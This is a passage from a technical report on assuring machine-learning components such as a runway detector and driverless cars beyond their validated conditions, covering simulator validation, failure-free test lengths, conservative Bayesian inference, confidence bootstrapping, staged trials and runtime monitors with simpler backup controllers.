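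A simulator therefore needs to be validated for a particular use. Practitioners from several companies who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator may be realistic enough for testing how a car plans its route but not for testing its cameras, because reflections, shadows and materials are expensive to reproduce.

Engineers usually validate a simulator with matched runs. The airline would fly a few real approaches in rain, record the weather and flight path, and recreate each approach in the simulator. It would then run the detector on both sets of images and compare the quantities that matter in the hazard analysis, such as the sideways error in the runway's position, because images that look realistic may not produce realistic errors. If the simulated error differed from the real one by at most 1.5 metres over ten pairs, engineers might add 1.5 metres to every simulated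 error before comparing it with the safety limit. This margin is only a rough bound, because even if the next approach is drawn from the same conditions as the ten, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its difference will be larger than any of theirs. For rain heavier than in any of the ten, the chance is unknown.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) carried out matched runs with a model car on indoor tracks. They tested a neural network that steered from camera images and a system that used conventional algorithms and a depth sensor to find obstacles. Each drove in reality and in simulation. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In a mixed-reality test, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left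 its lane.

| System and course | Real | Simulated | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

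The table shows both kinds of mistake. At the bend, simulation produced five failures of the camera network that did not happen in reality, and it missed four real failures of the depth-sensor system. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true obstacle positions, it passed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so the missed failures came from sensing. The unfamiliar room is the closest case to an extension beyond validated conditions, because the network had learned to drive in another room. It failed every real run in the new room but passed every simulated one. The samples are small and the car is a toy, so the rates can't be applied to full-size vehicles, but the direction of these errors is what matters for a safety case.

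Mixed reality matched the real results best because it kept the real camera images. This limits its use for testing whether the system can operate in rain. Engineers must either fly the aircraft in rain to get those images or add simulated rain to dry ones, and it is uncertain whether the simulated rain is realistic enough.

A simulator can match the real system in the conditions used to tune it and be inaccurate in others. Lambertenghi and colleagues sent identical steering commands to a real car and its simulated copy. The simulated car's turning radius was too small by 0.16 metres on right turns, where the real radius averaged 1.14 metres, and by 0.81 metres on left turns, where it averaged 1.79 metres. They think the simulator was probably calibrated on right turns. A team that validated it only on right turns would have found it fairly accurate.

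The airline risks the same circularity if it tunes its simulator on dry approaches. Matching other dry approaches would show that the aircraft and runway models work, but would not test the model of water on the lens. Engineers can measure parts of that model separately, for example by spraying a real camera with water at known rates in a laboratory. They also need to keep some of their few wet approaches out of the tuning, because agreement with the approaches used to adjust the simulator shows only that the adjustment worked.

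### How much risk remains, and when to stop

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that completing a list of scenarios doesn't by itself give a team a reason to stop testing. The team can cover every item on the list and still not know the probability of failure in service. To calculate that probability, it needs the failure probability in each category of scenario, weighted by the category's share of real operation.

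They propose basing the decision to stop on how much of this risk an assessor will accept. The test cases within a category must represent that category, or carry importance weights if engineers deliberately picked hard ones. A category with no tests leaves the same gap in the evidence as heavy rain did above.

Scenario tests are sometimes worse at finding faults than tests drawn at random from normal operation. Suppose there are ten categories and a budget of 1,000 tests, and a fault causes failures in 2% of cases in one category. Scenario testing with an equal split gives that category 100 tests and has an 87% chance of finding the fault. If the category makes up only 1% of operation, random testing gives it about ten tests and has an 18% chance. If it makes up half of operation, random testing gives it about 500 tests and is almost certain to find the fault. A fault in the larger category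 also matters fifty times as much, because it causes failures in 1% of all operation instead of 0.02%. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of the two methods assumes that engineers can remove a fault without creating another. That is questionable for a neural network, since retraining can change its output for any input.

They also propose a statistical test for simulators. In their worked example, 17 of 500 road scenarios ended in a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require at least 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The simulator fails because the confidence is only 83%. After engineers improve it, it produces 58 near misses in a new set of 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and narrowly passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

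That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a near-miss rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and another 50,000 simulated runs would not narrow that range. The example also checks the improved simulator against the same 500 road scenarios that revealed the first one's flaws, so a fresh road sample would be a better test. Zhao and colleagues note that a small real sample can mislead. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, 500 real scenarios would contain no failures about 95% of the time, and a simulator that never produced a failure would appear to match. They conclude that statistical agreement has to be combined with evidence that the physical models are sound. Simulated and real failure rates can also agree when the failures themselves are different.

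The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 makes such tests part of a longer process. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, developers identify hazardous behaviour, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and search for conditions that could trigger the behaviour. They evaluate the known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones through exploratory driving and long fleet tests. The standard gives an example of how to set the distance to be driven without a failure in these tests.

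An annex to the standard also lets developers split a rare event into two parts that are easier to measure. Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 approaches with strong reflections leads to a dangerous error. Weather and lighting records show, also with 95% confidence, that at most one in 200 approaches has such reflections. Together, these limits imply at most one dangerous error from reflections in 200,000 approaches. The two 5% chances of being wrong add up to at most 10%, so confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%. The figure covers only reflections and excludes any trigger that nobody has identified.

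### Joining the evidence in an argument

AMLAS, a method that Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York, organises the evidence for a learned component into a safety case. It has six stages: defining the component's role and surroundings, turning the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and justifying the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template that links a claim to its supporting evidence.

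The verification template separates three claims that test reports often combine: that the component passed the tests, that the test data were sufficient for the conditions in which it will operate, and that the test platform represented the real one. A simulated wet approach may give good evidence for the first claim, but the third requires matched runs. If the airline's case rests on an untested rain model, the template shows the gap but doesn't specify how much evidence would fill it. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements among their open questions.

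ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, makes much of this a requirement. Hawkins (2025) illustrates the requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body. Developers must test the component alone and as part of the system, set pass and fail criteria for each test, and assess differences between the development computer and the one in the vehicle. If the component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, they must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. This report is especially useful for an extension, because that team may be able to use a component that succeeds in only some of the new conditions.

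The example is a traffic-sign detector for British roads, adapted from one that Hawkins and Paterson also use for AMLAS. One safety requirement is to find a stop sign in its correct place in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins translates this and two other requirements, on false detections and position, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must achieve this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Because the score combines several kinds of error, developers have to justify why 0.90 is high enough to meet all three requirements.

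The training set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, all from Germany, so using the detector in Britain already extends it to new conditions. The developers compare the camera that took the images with the one on the target vehicle and delete signs that don't apply in Britain. The remaining images still lack signs that exist only in Britain, and British signs usually stand on the other side of the road. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones and inspect a random sample. They also use synthetic images in the final test set where real ones are unavailable. If the same tool makes the rain in both the training and test sets, a good score may show only that the detector can handle rain made by that tool.

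To test the detector in fog, the developers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images and find that its score stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Their method can also prove that, for each image tested, no haze below a certain level changes the detector's answer. The proof covers only those images and that mathematical model of haze. To use the result on a road, someone still has to work out what visibility in metres corresponds to 0.5, most naturally from real foggy images. If the road can be foggier than that, Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog.

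## How much new operating experience is needed, and how much of the old still counts?

Tests before use can show that the runway detector usually works in rain, but they will seldom reveal a dangerous error that occurs once in several thousand approaches, because few test programmes include that many real wet approaches. The airline needs a long record of real operation to find such errors, and it would like to count some of its years of dry-weather flying toward that record.

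### The length of a failure-free test

Call p the probability that the detector makes a dangerous error on one approach. If approaches are independent and p never changes, the probability of n approaches in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the airline wants evidence that p is no higher than 0.001. It picks n so that a detector with exactly that error rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

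(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the airline needs 2,995 wet approaches without a dangerous error. For small p, the answer is close to 3 ÷ p, so demonstrating a tenfold lower error rate takes about ten times as many approaches. If the test allows one error, the number needed for p = 0.001 rises to about 4,740.

Engineers call this result "95% confidence". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the figure describes how severely the test challenges a bad system, not a 95% probability that the error rate is below 0.001. Calculating such a probability requires stating how likely a good detector was before the test began.

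The best-known figure in the debate on driverless cars, 275 million miles, comes from the same formula. US drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 27 years if each drove 100,000 miles a year. If some fatalities did occur, the fleet would have to drive about five billion miles, by their method, to show a 20% improvement on human drivers.

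Littlewood and Strigini had made a more general argument in a 1993 article on validating "ultra-high dependability". Civil aviation rules require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the formula, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, which would keep 1,000 aircraft in the air day and night for more than 340 years. A system could therefore be far worse than required and still pass any feasible test. Other evidence can help, but only if it is very strong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) that assurance for far more operation than anyone has observed has to rest mostly on the confidence people had before the observation began.

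For design faults, Western aviation regulators don't ask for a statistical demonstration and accept evidence that the developer followed a demanding process. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider the nuclear approach more realistic, but add that a single nuclear protection system doesn't usually have to meet such an extreme target, because it is one of several layers. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a target of one failure in 1,000 demands for one software-based safety subsystem. That target needs only the 2,995 trials calculated above.

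### A rare condition inside a large record

Suppose a driverless fleet has covered 220 million miles without a particular kind of serious failure. We can then be 95% confident that its overall rate of such failures is below one per 73 million miles. The operator wants to extend the service to heavy rain at night, which made up 1 mile in 10,000 of the record. Those 22,000 miles support only a claim, at the same confidence level, that the failure rate in heavy rain at night is below one per 7,300 miles.

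If a fleet has driven 220 million miles but only 22,000 of them in heavy rain at night, the total can't rule out a serious problem in that condition. If the cars failed once in every 10,000 miles of heavy rain at night, they would still have an 11% chance of completing those 22,000 miles without a failure. In the old service, this would add only one failure per 100 million miles to the overall rate. If the extension raised the share of such miles to 10%, it would cause a failure every 100,000 miles. Collecting 275 million miles in heavy rain at night through the old service would require 2.75 trillion miles of driving. The same limit applies to any fleet's total mileage, including Waymo's.

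Operators therefore need to count exposure and failures separately for each condition. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a failure probability for each situation instead of pooling all the mileage. However, some situations yield almost no data. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into eight states, according to whether a car is at an intersection, whether it is moving fast, and whether it is braking. In the study's recordings of human drivers, cars began to brake while moving fast 2,870 times between intersections but only twice at intersections. The researchers had to estimate the rate at intersections from those two events.

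Deliberately collecting miles in the rare condition is much quicker than waiting for them to accumulate. The airline can schedule its detector-equipped aircraft on rainy routes, as long as it later weights the results by how often rain really occurs.

### Counting what was known before the test

Before a detector makes its first wet approach, its developers have already tested it, and a simple conventional monitor may check its output. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible error rates, and updates it with each observed success or failure.

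A full prior requires a probability for every possible error rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve, and when the record contains no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs much less. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from a simple case in which an expert makes a claim about a failure probability but has some doubt about it. CBI takes a few such statements, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives after the observed record.

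Suppose the assessor's only statement is that there is an 80% probability (θ) that the detector's error rate is at most 0.0001 (ε). The airline needs to show that the rate is at most 0.001 (p). Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on two values. After a failure-free record, the good 80% sits at exactly 0.0001, the least impressive value allowed, so that success counts as little as possible in its favour. The bad 20% sits just above 0.001, where a faulty detector is hardest to expose. After n approaches without an error:

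confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

After 1,731 approaches, the good case has a weight of 0.8 × 0.841, or 0.673, and the bad case has a weight of 0.2 × 0.177, or 0.035. The confidence is 0.673 ÷ (0.673 + 0.035), or 95%. The number of approaches needed depends heavily on the starting belief.

| Prior probability that the error rate is at most 0.0001 | Failure-free approaches for 95% confidence in 0.001 |
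|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The classical test does not account for the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who was 10% confident beforehand and then watched the detector pass all 2,995 approaches should be only 62% confident, although the correctly reported figure would be 95%.

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues assume that developers aimed for a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that they succeeded, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as people. With 10% prior confidence, the figure is 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million. The 90% case requires fewer miles than RAND's because it starts from a very strong belief, which someone has to justify. No amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim that the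 rate is below the developers' target, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

### Confidence bootstrapping

The prior matters most on the first day of use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suppose that developers claim a failure probability of one in a billion per use, that this claim has a 99% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong the true figure could be as bad as one in 1,000. The probability of an accident on the next use is then at most

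0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Reducing the chance of error in the safety argument would lower it, as would a period of accident-free use, which makes the worst possibilities less plausible. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would make no visible difference.

The reasoning behind starting small is that limited confidence justifies limited use, and safe use then justifies more. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". They ask how much further the system can run with an acceptable chance of no mishap, rather than whether its failure rate is below some tiny number. They call this amount of further operation the confidence horizon.

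In their simplest model, the assessor states a probability P that the system is free of dangerous faults, but makes no claim about how likely it is to fail if it has them. After a mishap-free period, the worst-case risk of a future mishap depends only on P and on the ratio of future to past operation. If P is 0.92 and the airline wants 95% confidence of no mishap, it can plan for five times as much operation as it has completed. After 100 safe approaches, it can authorise 500 more. If those are safe too, it has completed 600 and can authorise another 3,000. The risk at each stage is at most about 5%, and the total over all stages can't exceed 8%, the probability the assessor originally gave to the system having dangerous faults.

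| Future operation ÷ past operation | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, the required prior confidence is almost the same as the confidence it supports, so past operation has added almost nothing. This is Littlewood and Strigini's point again. In the upper rows, past operation supplies much of the confidence.

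A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a horizon of five times past operation lasts only √6 − 1, or 1.45, times as long as the fleet has already operated, so one safe year covers about the next year and a half. If production doubles after five years, the horizon immediately falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. An operator can avoid a sharp drop by raising production in steps.

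The assumption of a fault-free system suits a simple vehicle in a mine or factory, particularly one with a simple, well-verified safety monitor. Bishop and colleagues don't expect this assumption to hold for a car on public roads. They suggest assuming instead that the failure rate is too low to matter over the period in question, which works for a short pilot phase. In their example, an assessor has 80% confidence in a bound of one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no mishap. The operator can run one test vehicle for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If those 13 vehicle-months pass without a mishap, the nine vehicles can continue for another 4.3 months.

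In this model, a single mishap reduces confidence to zero. That is reasonable in the first 100,000 kilometres of a system meant to have one accident per 100 million kilometres, but unhelpful later, because even an acceptable system will eventually have an accident. The more serious limit for an extension is that the model only covers future operation of the same kind. For example, 600 safe approaches in drizzle justify 3,000 more in drizzle, but they don't justify any in a thunderstorm. Bishop and colleagues warn specifically against using summer operation to predict winter operation.

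### Carrying the old record into new conditions

The airline still has its dry-weather record. It would waste information by discarding that record, but counting it in full would mean assuming that nothing important has changed. Regulators face the same problem when they give credit for miles driven elsewhere, as California's do.

Zhao and colleagues propose an intermediate treatment for an operator that has driven safely in city A and wants to move to city B. The assessor states a probability φ that B is no worse than A, and CBI then finds the worst prior consistent with that probability. They assume 69 million fatality-free miles in A, enough for 95% confidence there. If φ is 1, the operator needs no miles in B. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million. If φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million needed to assess A from nothing. They explain that this comparison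 is not quite fair, because the assessment of A starts with strong evidence about A's own failure rate, while the assessment of B starts only with B's resemblance to A.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, published a version in August 2026 in which the new conditions have their own prior evidence too. They keep the vehicle and the city fixed and change the season. The unit of experience is a scenario, a short sequence of traffic events. They impose three constraints:

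- the failure probability per scenario under the old conditions is at most ε with probability θ;
- the failure probability under the new conditions is also at most ε with probability θ;
- the new failure probability is no higher than the old one with probability φ.

In their example, ε is 0.0001, θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.9. The claim is that the new failure probability is at most 0.001. With 200 failure-free new scenarios and no old ones, they report 0.844 confidence in this claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free old scenarios raises the confidence to about 0.899. They conclude that 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones.

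They omit the proof, and the two confidence figures do not appear to follow from the constraints. CBI is supposed to report the lowest confidence that any permitted prior gives, so one permitted prior with a lower result refutes a figure. The table gives such a prior. Each weight is the prior probability multiplied by the chance of the failure-free record.

| Prior probability | Old failure probability | New failure probability | Weight after 200 new scenarios | Weight after 1,000 old and 200 new |
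|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.686 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.098 | 0.000 |

The prior meets all three constraints. The old failure probability is at most 0.0001 in the first two rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.8. The new failure probability is at most 0.0001 in the first and last rows, whose probabilities also add up to 0.8. The new conditions are worse than the old only in the second row, which has probability 0.1, so they are no worse with probability 0.9.

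The claim is true in the first and last rows. The confidence is (0.686 + 0.098) ÷ 0.948, or 0.827, without the old record and 0.621 ÷ 0.733, or 0.847, with it. To three decimal places, 0.847 is the lowest confidence that any permitted prior gives with the old record. The constraints allow only a 10% probability that the new conditions are worse, and this prior assigns all of it to a system that was perfect before and is unsafe now, the case that the old record can't rule out.

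On these corrected figures, the old record raises confidence by two percentage points instead of more than five. Reaching 0.847 with new scenarios alone would take about 363, so the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 163 new ones. The published figure of 120 is therefore roughly right, and slightly cautious. It is hard to reconcile with the published confidences, though, because by the two-point formula, going from 0.844 to 0.899 on new scenarios alone would take about 550. Until the proof is available, an assessor should not rely on 0.844 or 0.899.

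Collecting more old evidence raises confidence only up to a point. With 200 new scenarios, confidence peaks at about 0.858 with some 2,200 old scenarios, then falls to 0.755 with 10,000, which is lower than with no old scenarios at all. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in 2020 and described such a record as "too good to be true". As a perfect run grows very long, it becomes more likely that the old conditions were exceptionally easy, in which case the run provides the least evidence about the new ones. An assessor who finds this absurd presumably holds some further belief, for example that a system can't be perfect in one season and poor in the next, and could add that belief as a constraint if there is evidence for it.

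The direction of the change matters more than the arithmetic. The example moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, so a 90% belief in "no worse than before" (φ = 0.9) seems fair. Most extensions move toward harder conditions, as the airline's does in going from dry daylight to rain and dusk. If φ falls to 0.8 with everything else unchanged, the constraints permit a prior in which every bad possibility for the new conditions is paired with a perfect old record. Counting the 1,000 old scenarios then lowers confidence from 0.827 to 0.765. For rain at the runway, nobody could justify a φ as high as 0.8.

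There is a simpler argument for harsher conditions. Suppose engineers could show that a dangerous error is at most 100 times as likely in rain as in dry weather. Then 300,000 dry approaches without a dangerous error, which limit the dry rate to one in 100,000, would limit the wet rate to one in 1,000. About 3,000 error-free wet approaches would give the same limit. But engineers would need tests in rain to establish the factor of 100, which would have its own uncertainty and would have to apply to dangerous errors rather than errors in general. Those tests may take enough wet data that the airline no longer needs the dry record.

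### Logs that omit the type of failure

So far every record has had no failures. Once a failure occurs, the amount of detail in the log affects what the airline can claim. A runway detector can miss a runway that is there, or draw a box around something that is not a runway. Many logs would record both as a "detection error".

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that losing this detail can be harmful even if the analysis is cautious. The paper considers a monitor that allows or stops a car's planned movement, and can fail by stopping a safe movement or allowing a dangerous one. It applies CBI with and without the type of each failure. The results are identical as long as there are no failures, but they differ after one failure.

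A simplified case shows the reason. Suppose the runway detector is either good, with one error in 10,000 approaches, or bad, with one in 1,000, and that nobody knows how its errors divide between the two types. If the log shows only "an error", that is ten times as likely from the bad detector, so the odds in favour of the good one fall by a factor of 10. If the log shows "a missed runway", the odds could fall further in the worst case. A good detector might miss a runway only once in a million approaches, while nearly all of a bad detector's errors might be misses. A miss would then be about 1,000 times as likely from the bad detector. Recovering the earlier confidence would take about 2,600 further failure-free approaches in the first case and 7,700 in the second.

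In the example from Salako and Muhammad, the assessor is 90% confident of an error rate near one in ten billion. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, the analysis with failure types requires about ten trillion further correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as the analysis without them. If the assessor can't state a minimum probability for each type of failure, confidence drops to zero after one failure and never recovers. CBI guarantees the most pessimistic answer only for the evidence and statistical model the analyst gives it. Leaving out the failure types changes the model, so the guarantee no longer covers the question that matters.

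They also give a method for existing logs that lack this information. The analyst lists every possible division of the failures, computes the confidence for each, and reports the lowest. With two failures, there are three possible divisions: two missed runways, two false boxes, or one of each.

Salako and Muhammad recommend logging the software version, operating conditions and inputs for each decision, so that someone can later work out the correct decision independently. That is difficult when the system intervened. If a car braked and nothing happened, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. For an extension, recording the operating conditions is at least as useful as recording the failure type, because without them nobody can separate the 22,000 relevant miles from the 220 million.

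### Approaches that are not independent

All these formulas treat approaches as independent of one another, but real failures tend to cluster. A storm can produce the same reflection on every approach for three hours. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, mention a car that makes several mistakes in a row when driving conditions change suddenly.

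Suppose the airline's 2,995 wet approaches took place in only 30 storms, and that within a storm the detector either works throughout or fails throughout. The record then amounts to 30 trials. With 95% confidence, the detector fails in fewer than 9.5% of storms, which is a much weaker limit than one approach in 1,000.

When Salako and Zhao include doubt about independence in a CBI analysis, failure-free running can eventually reduce confidence. A long run without errors may mean that the detector is reliable, or that conditions have been persistently mild. If the assessor can't exclude the second explanation, more error-free running makes it more credible. In some of their scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one, presumably because isolated failures among many successes are evidence against long runs of luck. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically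 Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* reports that confidence computed under independence can end up as the most optimistic value consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

Bishop and colleagues reply that independence is an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. The evidence supports this within limits. The results with and without independence stay close for longer when the assessor starts with high confidence in the system and little doubt about independence, and in some cases assuming independence is itself conservative. An airline can't know in advance that it is in one of those cases, so it should at least report the number of separate storms, airports and days alongside the number of approaches.

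### When the software changes too

*Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to a driverless car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from the miles already driven. On that view, a developer that updates its software every month can never accumulate more than a month's evidence.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, agree that repeating a full road programme for every update would probably be unaffordable. They suggest that developers start with a reasonable, evidence-based expectation that the system will meet its safety target, then use operating data to strengthen or correct it. CBI can quantify part of this. The calculation for cities A and B also applies to an old and a new version of the software, so in the same example, a 99% belief that the update did no harm would leave about 19 million miles to drive.

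That belief needs support for each update. Developers often point to a falling rate of disengagements, the occasions on which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues object that a downward trend over many versions does not mean that every version was an improvement, and the latest version is the one that matters. The rate also depends on the drivers, who may pay less attention as the system improves and miss dangerous situations, which would lower the rate without making the car safer.

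A separate conventional safety monitor strengthens the case for counting old operating experience. If the monitor stays the same and prevents most accidents, changing the learned component may have little effect on the accident rate. The rate could still change, because a retrained component will make different errors and the monitor may be worse at catching them.

Once the developer has retrained the runway detector for rain, the airline proposes to use new software in new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave that combination to future work. Until that work is done, the airline has little basis for treating its record in dry conditions as evidence of how the retrained detector will perform in rain, except for what the record shows about the parts that did not change.

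### Who chooses the prior?

Raising prior confidence from 50% to 90% cuts the test from 3,270 approaches to 830, so a developer has an incentive to state a high number. Many engineers would rather not put a number on prior confidence at all. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, thinks they are wrong. He summarises their objection as "don't make up numbers!", with the advice to invest in hazard analysis, good design and verification instead.

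One reply is that anyone who lets passengers rely on a new detector already believes it is probably safe, and stating that belief as a number lets others challenge it. Bishop and colleagues add that claims of extreme safety sometimes turn out to be false, and that decision-makers lose a basic check on errors if formal arguments leave out this possibility.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints, and that the worst-case prior shows how little those constraints guarantee. The prior is sometimes misunderstood as the assessor's opinion, though it may allow only for a system that is either perfect or barely unacceptable, which no sensible person believes. They also stress that conservatism is relative, since a prior that is pessimistic for one claim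 may be optimistic for another. An analyst therefore has to find the worst case afresh for each claim.

None of this shows where the 80% or 90% should come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of past systems that passed similar checks proved as safe as their developers claimed. Conventional safety software has at least some record of this, and it is sobering. Besides Ariane 5, Bishop and colleagues cite early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Hardly any record exists for neural networks used outside their validated conditions. The airline should therefore show its result for several priors, including a sceptical one. If the case for flying in rain holds with a prior of 90% but fails with one of 50%, the assessor's decision depends more on the evidence for the prior than on the flights.

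## How are the first steps beyond the old limits kept safe?

Whatever prior the assessor accepts, the airline eventually has to use its runway detector on a real approach in rain for the first time. Test pilots face the same problem whenever they fly a new aircraft faster than it has flown before, and their routine is a good place to start.

### Predict, fly, compare

One danger at higher speed is flutter, a vibration of the wing or tail that draws energy from the airflow and can tear the structure apart. Engineers watch the damping, which measures how quickly a small vibration dies away. Before each flight, they calculate the damping they expect at the next speed. The pilot then flies at that speed, and they continue only if the measured damping is within a preset limit of the calculated value, 0.3 percentage points in this invented programme.

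| Speed | Predicted damping | Measured damping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 4.0% | 3.9% | Continue |
| 320 knots | 3.5% | 3.4% | Continue |
| 340 knots | 3.0% | 2.5% | Stop |

The aircraft is still safe at 340 knots because vibrations die out as long as the damping is positive. The team stops because its calculation was wrong, so it no longer knows what will happen at 360 knots.

This works because damping usually changes gradually, so the measurements reveal a problem before it becomes dangerous. A learned component's errors may increase suddenly instead. For example, the detector might find the runway reliably at 1, 2 and 3 millimetres of rain per hour but lose it at 4, when drops on the lens begin to merge. A single flight also provides little evidence about an error rate, whereas a flutter test produces a usable damping figure in minutes.

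The airline can still write down its predictions, set limits before seeing the results, and begin where the pilot has room to recover, such as in light rain under high cloud at an airport with a long runway. It can change one condition at a time and predict something measurable on every approach, such as the sideways error of the box. If the simulator predicted a typical error of two metres and the real one is four, the team should stop and investigate even though nothing has failed.

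*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes a staged release for four experimental road vehicles. The team began with manual driving at up to about 5 km/h, then drove manually on test sites without that limit. Next it tested automated functions with safety drivers, rehearsed the demonstration without guests, and showed the vehicles to the public on a test track in May 2023. The team decided early which documents each stage would require, so that anyone could trace a delay to its cause. An outside certification agency recommended for or against each release, and a committee decided by judging the remaining risk.

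### When to stop a trial

A committee can defend its judgment more easily if it has agreed on a stopping rule. Suppose the airline predicts that pilots will have to reject the detector's guidance on 2% of approaches in light rain. It plans a stage of 50 approaches, expects one rejection, and agrees to stop at the fourth. If the prediction is right, the rule stops the stage less than 2% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, it stops the stage about 75% of the time. A dangerous error that nobody corrected should end the trial immediately, however few rejections there have been.

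The rule is much weaker if the team can retry a failed stage. A detector with a 10% rejection rate has a 25% chance of passing a stage in one attempt, but a 58% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. After a stop, the team should therefore find the cause before flying again, and report the failed attempts along with the successful one. Once a stage succeeds, confidence bootstrapping can help set the length of the next one.

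### A simpler controller in reserve

Small steps only limit how often the detector meets new conditions. To limit the consequences of its mistakes, engineers can add a runtime monitor and a simpler controller that takes over when the monitor detects that the aircraft is close to exceeding a limit. The simpler controller only has to keep the aircraft safe, not complete the task, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

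*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three versions of this arrangement. A filter makes small changes to the learned controller's commands. A switch substitutes a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control to the learned controller. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until the aircraft meets a stated condition.

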